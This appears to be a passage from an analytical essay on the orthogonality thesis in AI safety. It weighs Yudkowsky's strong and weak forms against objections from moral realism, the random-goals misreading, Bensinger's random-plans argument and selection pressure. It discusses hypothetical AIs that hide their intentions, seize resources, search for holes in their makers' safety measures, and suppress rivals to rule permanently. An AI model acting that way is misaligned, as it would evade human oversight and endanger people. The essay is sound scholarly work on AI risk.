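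The payment comparison helps less here than it did against the objection that translating "paperclip" into new physics takes work. An agent that works for pay can find out what the aliens will pay for, but nobody can tell an agent that wants phlogiston for its own sake what should count as phlogiston. That agent can still settle on one interpretation and pursue it as efficiently as any other agent. Taylor's view instead casts doubt on whether an agent will keep its original goal as it becomes more intelligent.

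This problem need not refute the strong form, which requires only that some agent with the goal can exist. An agent that already understood physics and had a precise definition of a paperclip might never face it. Refuting the strong form would require showing that every efficient design mixes goals with beliefs so thoroughly that a builder can't vary one without harming the other. That would also undermine Yudkowsky's answer to the 2 + 2 = 5 test, because his answer assumes that goals and beliefs can be separated.

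The mathematics of expected utility may seem to show something like this. Suppose an agent thinks that iron is equally likely to be under a north hill or a south hill. Digging under the correct hill would yield 100 paperclips in the north or 120 in the south. The agent expects 50 paperclips from the north and 60 from the south, so it digs in the south. A second agent gives the north hill a probability of 2/3, but values paperclips half as much if the iron is there. It scores the north at 2/3 × 1/2 × 100, or about 33, and the south at 1/3 × 120, or 40. Both scores are two-thirds of the first agent's, so the two agents will make the same choice whatever the yields are.

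An observer therefore can't tell from the two agents' choices which part is belief and which is value. But a builder who knew how either agent worked could still replace its utility function and leave its probabilities alone. Whether that remains true of efficient agents, which can only approximate these calculations, is an open question.

### The moral realist's objection

In his summary for Caplan, Yudkowsky rejected the view that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it. The Arbital entry calls this view universalist moral internalism. He distinguishes it from the more common kind of internalism, which holds that people who sincerely call an act right are saying, in part, that it motivates them. The common kind is compatible with orthogonality because it implies nothing about what motivates a paperclip maximizer.

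A universalist could defend their view by refusing to call a paperclip maximizer intelligent, or by denying that it truly understands morality. Yudkowsky replies that such definitions don't change what the agent can do. If it can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, it is just as dangerous under any definition. To contradict the thesis, the universalist has to claim that indifference to morality would make the agent worse at something, such as predicting or planning.

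*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), an essay by a moral realist, comes close to claiming this. The author believes that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, and that we discover them by reflection, as we discover that no bachelor can be married, so a superintelligence that is good at reasoning in general should discover them too. The author compares morality to chess. Someone could deliberately build a good reasoner that was bad at chess, but good reasoners will usually be good at it.

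The essay relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. The author thinks that a fully rational person would see that this indifference is senseless and lose it, and that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

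The example does show that a preference can seem irrational even when it rests on no factual mistake. But the man seems irrational partly because his preferences change in a way that makes him a bad planner. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain as much as anyone, so he will try to cancel the operation he scheduled on Monday. A paperclip maximizer has the same goal every day, so it doesn't have this problem.

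A commenter on the essay pointed out that even if moral truths exist, the argument must also assume that they motivate those who know them, and the author agreed. Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample, since some of them understand moral rules well but don't care about them. The author replies that humans often fail to do what they know they have most reason to do, and that a fully rational AI would not. But this assumes that the AI has a reason to be moral whatever its goals are, which Yudkowsky denies.

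Yudkowsky's own answer is that a paperclip maximizer never computes what is right. He suggests picturing an agent that considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. People who instead picture it as holding a rival morality, with paperclips as the highest good, may wonder why such an intelligent being can't see that human morality is better justified. But when the agent takes a person apart for their atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. When it rewrites its own code, it calculates how many paperclips the new code would lead to, without considering whether the code is justified.

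If this is right, such an agent's behavior is not evidence about morality. Someone who watched it, however long, could learn which actions produce paperclips, but not whether paperclips are worth making.

The realist can still doubt that an agent limited to such questions could become superintelligent. One commenter on the essay sketched a program that picks whichever future contains more paperclips. The author granted that someone could write it, but doubted that a system could learn to predict the world that well without developing general reasoning that led it to care about other things. Yudkowsky has no proof that it could, since he gives his formal agents unlimited computing power, which avoids the question. But the realist hasn't identified any wrong prediction or failed plan that would result from the agent never asking what was right.

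## Does either form predict what goals real AIs will have?

Neither form predicts what goals real AIs will have. If both are true, a superintelligence could want paperclips and be no less capable for wanting them. Predicting that anyone will build one requires the further claim that some actual method of building AI is likely to produce an agent with this goal. Many people have nevertheless adopted the random-goals reading, on which the thesis predicts that AIs will have arbitrary goals, or that every goal is equally likely.

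Yudkowsky doesn't make the further claim in the Arbital entry, and his draft notes there give reasons to doubt it. He writes that in practice some goals "might be much harder to build and test than others". For example, developers may have to build the first advanced AI's goals from elements simple enough for it to learn, and Christiano worried that only goals about an AI's own sensory input might be feasible. Yudkowsky also allows that some agents' apparent goals may shift as the agents become more intelligent. Both forms could still be true, because a goal can be hard to instill in an AI even if an AI with that goal would work perfectly well.

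In the same notes, Yudkowsky names two claims that do concern real AIs. Implementation dependence is the claim that humans have methods varied enough to produce both AIs with good values and AIs without them. Pragmatic inevitability is the claim that almost every feasible method leads to an agent that behaves as if it were optimizing one particular goal. If that goal were, say, gaining influence, a paperclip maximizer might never exist even if it were possible and efficient. Yudkowsky bases his policy argument on implementation dependence, but even that claim doesn't establish how likely each outcome is. It would be true whether one method in a thousand produced AIs with good values or 999 did.

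### "Creating" and "the existence of"

The wording of the strong form may have encouraged the confusion. The Arbital entry used to say that there is no extra difficulty "in creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal", beyond the tractability of the goal. Yudkowsky changed this to "in the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal" on 19 November 2023, according to the entry's revision history. An earlier revision had similarly replaced a phrase further down about "specifying" an agent with one about the agent's "necessary internal cognition".

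A reader of the older sentence could reasonably conclude that anyone able to build a superintelligence could give it any tractable goal with no further work. It would have been strange for Yudkowsky to believe this, because it implies that building an AI that wants people to flourish is no harder than working out how to help them flourish, and he had long argued that it is much harder. Even after the edit, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) still described the strong form as the claim that there is no special difficulty "in building" a superintelligence with a bizarre goal.

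Even the older sentence doesn't support the claim that AIs will have random goals. If builders could give an AI any goal with equal ease, its goal would depend on what they wanted, and very few of them want an AI that fills the universe with paperclips.

### From possible to probable

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses advocates of AI safety of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged but otherwise relies on a bolder one. The author thinks people move from the modest claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that there is a substantial chance of it, or to the claim that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so that friendly AI is extremely unlikely. The author doesn't accuse Bostrom or Armstrong of intending this, but thinks their language invited it. The name is part of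 the problem, since many people who know some statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

The author ran two polls to find out how common the confusion was. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have at most "an extremely weak relationship". One reader noted that they might have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. That result is also doubtful, because an early commenter had called the statistical option clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it. The author estimated that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis misread it, a range so wide that the polls probably did little to narrow it.

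The essay's published examples are better evidence that the reading exists. The clearest is a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues, which cites Bostrom for the statement that a superintelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary". The philosopher William MacAskill wrote that an AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's, but he was describing a particular scenario, and he could believe this for other reasons. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think we will. He was putting the burden of proof on optimists, not claiming that all goals are equally likely. None of these examples comes from Yudkowsky or MIRI.

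In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separated two statements that the first poll had combined. He thought something like "no statistical relationship" between intelligence and goals was right for a collection such as the intelligent programs among all 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte programs. He thought it much less likely that an AI made by human programmers would have a goal drawn uniformly at random, even though he was pessimistic about AI.

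A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose one in every million intelligent programs wants what people want. Someone who picked a program blindly would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a good one. But if a training method made each good program ten million times as likely to result as each bad one, the chance of getting a good one would be

10,000,000 / (10,000,000 + 999,999) ≈ 91%

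Both forms of the thesis are compatible with either figure. One commenter borrowed an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: people could in principle give cars any goals, but we can infer almost nothing from that about the goals cars will have.

The essay lists several ways good goals could be likely. Nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with people, and building one might not be much harder than building any other kind. Copying or re-evolving brains might also be the easiest route to advanced AI, and the resulting AIs might have motives like those of the animals they came from. The author also points out that Bostrom departs from the random-goals reading when he writes that simple goals like maximizing paperclips would be easier to give an AI. If Bostrom is right, simple goals are likelier than others, but they are not the ones we would choose.

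The essay concludes that the thesis, properly understood, is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose went further and called it trivial, false or unintelligible. Belrose linked to an X post in which Yudkowsky wrote that if a superintelligence can calculate which actions would fill a galaxy with paperclips, one can "just as easily" have a superintelligence that performs them. Like "creating", "just as easily" is ambiguous. It could mean that the second superintelligence needs no more machinery than the first, which is the strong form, or that it would be no harder for engineers to build.

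The thesis would be false if it were a claim about how often different goals will occur in real AIs. One objection to it was that AIs now learn from data, and the data needed to instill some goals are harder to get. This is a good reason to expect some goals more than others, but it doesn't show that an agent with one of the rarer goals would be defective.

The thesis is trivial only to people who already accept the weak form. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky planned to build a superintelligence that he hoped would find the right goals by itself, and the thesis removes the reason for that hope. The strong form isn't trivial on any reading, since Christiano and Taylor both gave serious reasons to doubt that agents can keep arbitrary goals without any disadvantage.

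### Bensinger's random plans

MIRI's case for expecting disaster does use random sampling, but it samples an AI's plans rather than its goals. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all those that could be written in a formal language, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). Bensinger thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. A plan this ambitious is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat.

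Every plan in this example has the same fixed goal, inventing brain emulation, which people might choose themselves. The passage would therefore be just as alarming if developers could pick an AI's objective exactly. Bensinger had called it a misconception to locate the danger in anything murky about "agents". Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to this framing for much the same reason, because he was worried about agents that try to achieve goals.

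To connect the example to real AIs, Bensinger needs the further claim that current machine learning is on track to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that people's plans are usually safe either because they are weak or because they come from human brains, with all the machinery those brains share. AI systems, he says, lack that machinery and won't stay weak.

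Readers of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argued about what "random" meant. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't sample at random from all the networks that perform well. It adjusts a network in many small steps, which favors some solutions over others. Defenders replied that random sampling can be biased, and that weighting plans by length already favors simple ones. Pope answered that one can describe any training process as random sampling from some distribution, so to predict disaster, Bensinger would have to say which distribution training resembles and how it differs from the one behind human plans.

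Pope is right about this. He also argued that networks trained on data from humans pick up some human tendencies. One commenter then proposed a clearer version of Bensinger's argument, that human biology and culture shape human plans and large neural networks will lack those influences. The commenter granted that human data might help, but thought it was up to optimists to show that things would therefore be fine. So the disagreement is about how much networks pick up from human data, and whether it's enough to make their plans safe.

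Another commenter didn't see why most sampled plans would be lethal even if the sampling were as Bensinger described. Bensinger gives no formula for the weighting, but a common choice is to halve a plan's probability for every extra bit of length. If working lethal plans were typically 20 bits longer than working harmless ones, each would be about a million (2^20) times less likely to be sampled, so there would have to be more than a million times as many of them for most sampled working plans to be lethal. The commenter guessed that Bensinger expected lethal plans to come in many more working variations. They may, but Bensinger doesn't estimate how many more.

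### What Yudkowsky told Caplan

Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis for Caplan was the first step of a longer argument. Yudkowsky, in *So Far* (2016), asked which of four statements Caplan denied:

1. The orthogonality thesis is true, and AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI doesn't need to hate people to hurt them, because many different goals give it reasons to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions.
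3. AIs may gain abilities very quickly or become far more capable than people.
4. Together these make unfriendly AI a critical problem, because AI is not automatically nice and "by default does things we regard as harmful".

Caplan accepted the second statement and rejected the third and fourth. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species, including ours, is automatically nice. He wrote that for the conclusion to follow, Yudkowsky would have to replace the first statement with the claim that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found that claim plausible, but only because governments would make such AIs on purpose.

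His complaint is sound. Instrumental convergence makes the danger greater than the first statement alone suggests, since an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still have reasons to take people's resources. But the argument also needs an estimate of how often developers will end up with such an AI. Yudkowsky replied under Caplan's post that "only probabilities matter", though he was discussing the word "possibility" in the third statement. He then asked whether Caplan thought AIs as bad as a paperclip maximizer were improbable unless governments made them deliberately. He was right to ask this, but neither form of the thesis answers it.

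Yudkowsky had further reasons for pessimism. A commenter on the 2022 essay quoted the four statements as proof that he inferred the difficulty of alignment from orthogonality, but partly retracted the claim when someone pointed out that the original goes on to explain why the problem might be hard. Yudkowsky compares superhuman AI to a rocket, because extreme capability puts stresses on a design that ordinary engineering practice doesn't prepare it for. He also compares it to a probe on its way to Neptune, which engineers can't fix if the fault is in the antenna that receives their corrections, and to cryptography, because an AI that goes wrong may search intelligently for holes in its makers' safety measures. He adds that developers' immediate incentives don't push them to solve these problems.

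These reasons bear directly on what people are likely to build, and they can be wrong even if the orthogonality thesis is right. Yudkowsky lists some surprises that could lead to a good outcome: he might be wrong to reject moral internalism, Friendly AI might be far easier than it looks, or methods for making weaker systems safe might work surprisingly well on superhuman ones. Only the first would threaten the orthogonality thesis.

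Yudkowsky comes closest to the random-goals reading in a later conversation with Aryeh Englander, which Bensinger quotes in his post for MIRI. He says that the less we can trust arguments about the future, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in "a randomized configuration", and almost no such configurations contain humans. He calls this an intuition pump, not a fully valid argument. It concerns outcomes rather than goals, but if it held, ignorance would be a reason to expect disaster. Englander objected that other researchers' models imply much lower risk, so uncertainty about whose model is right should reduce the estimate. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could make a flawed flying machine fly by recruiting more optimists with theories about why it should.

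The comparison with random configurations is useful only to the extent that developers lack control. Almost no arrangement of steel and rubber is a working car, yet factories make working cars every day. Bensinger argues that AI developers have nothing like a factory's control, because they can't design the traits they want directly and must reward behavior that stands in for them, and because they can't safely give an AI real opportunities to kill people in order to train it not to. If he is right, we have a reason to expect unintended goals, but not a reason to think that every goal is equally likely.

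### Does competition favor some goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* does predict that competition will favor real AIs whose goals promote intelligence, better models of the world and keeping more options open. Its author doesn't expect these AIs to be kind to people. The argument comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who held that competition turns agents toward drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, whatever goals they began with.

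The author offers human history as weak evidence. People still have the appetites evolution gave them, but the urge to explore the next valley has grown into an urge to map the cosmic microwave background. The example suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. It's less clear that they converge, since the author also lists monasteries, animal welfare and fictional characters among the things humans now care about. One commenter doubted that competition favors intelligence in every environment, arguing that ants do very well without much of it and that a world where small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources might favor huge numbers of simple agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe.

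The author raises a harder objection, that an agent with a stupid goal might need to win only once. If it gained enough power to suppress all its rivals, competition could no longer remove it. The author answers that holding such power forever would take great intelligence, because the agent would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. But a ruling paperclip maximizer would have every reason to do this work for the sake of its paperclips, so it would not have to value intelligence for its own sake.

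Defenders of orthogonality also replied that the essay argued against a claim Yudkowsky never made, that all goals were equally likely to emerge from training or competition. They said that even the strong form concerns what someone who deeply understood intelligence could design. This answers the argument from competition well, but it doesn't answer the essay's separate claim that keeping a pointless goal would hinder an agent.

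The author names some results that would count against the prediction. Capable models might keep to their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changed, or agents with narrow, fixed goals might regularly beat agents that pursued intelligence in complex environments. Such experiments could tell us a good deal about the AIs that present methods produce, but they couldn't refute the weak form, because a goal that never survives training might still survive in a mind designed by other means.
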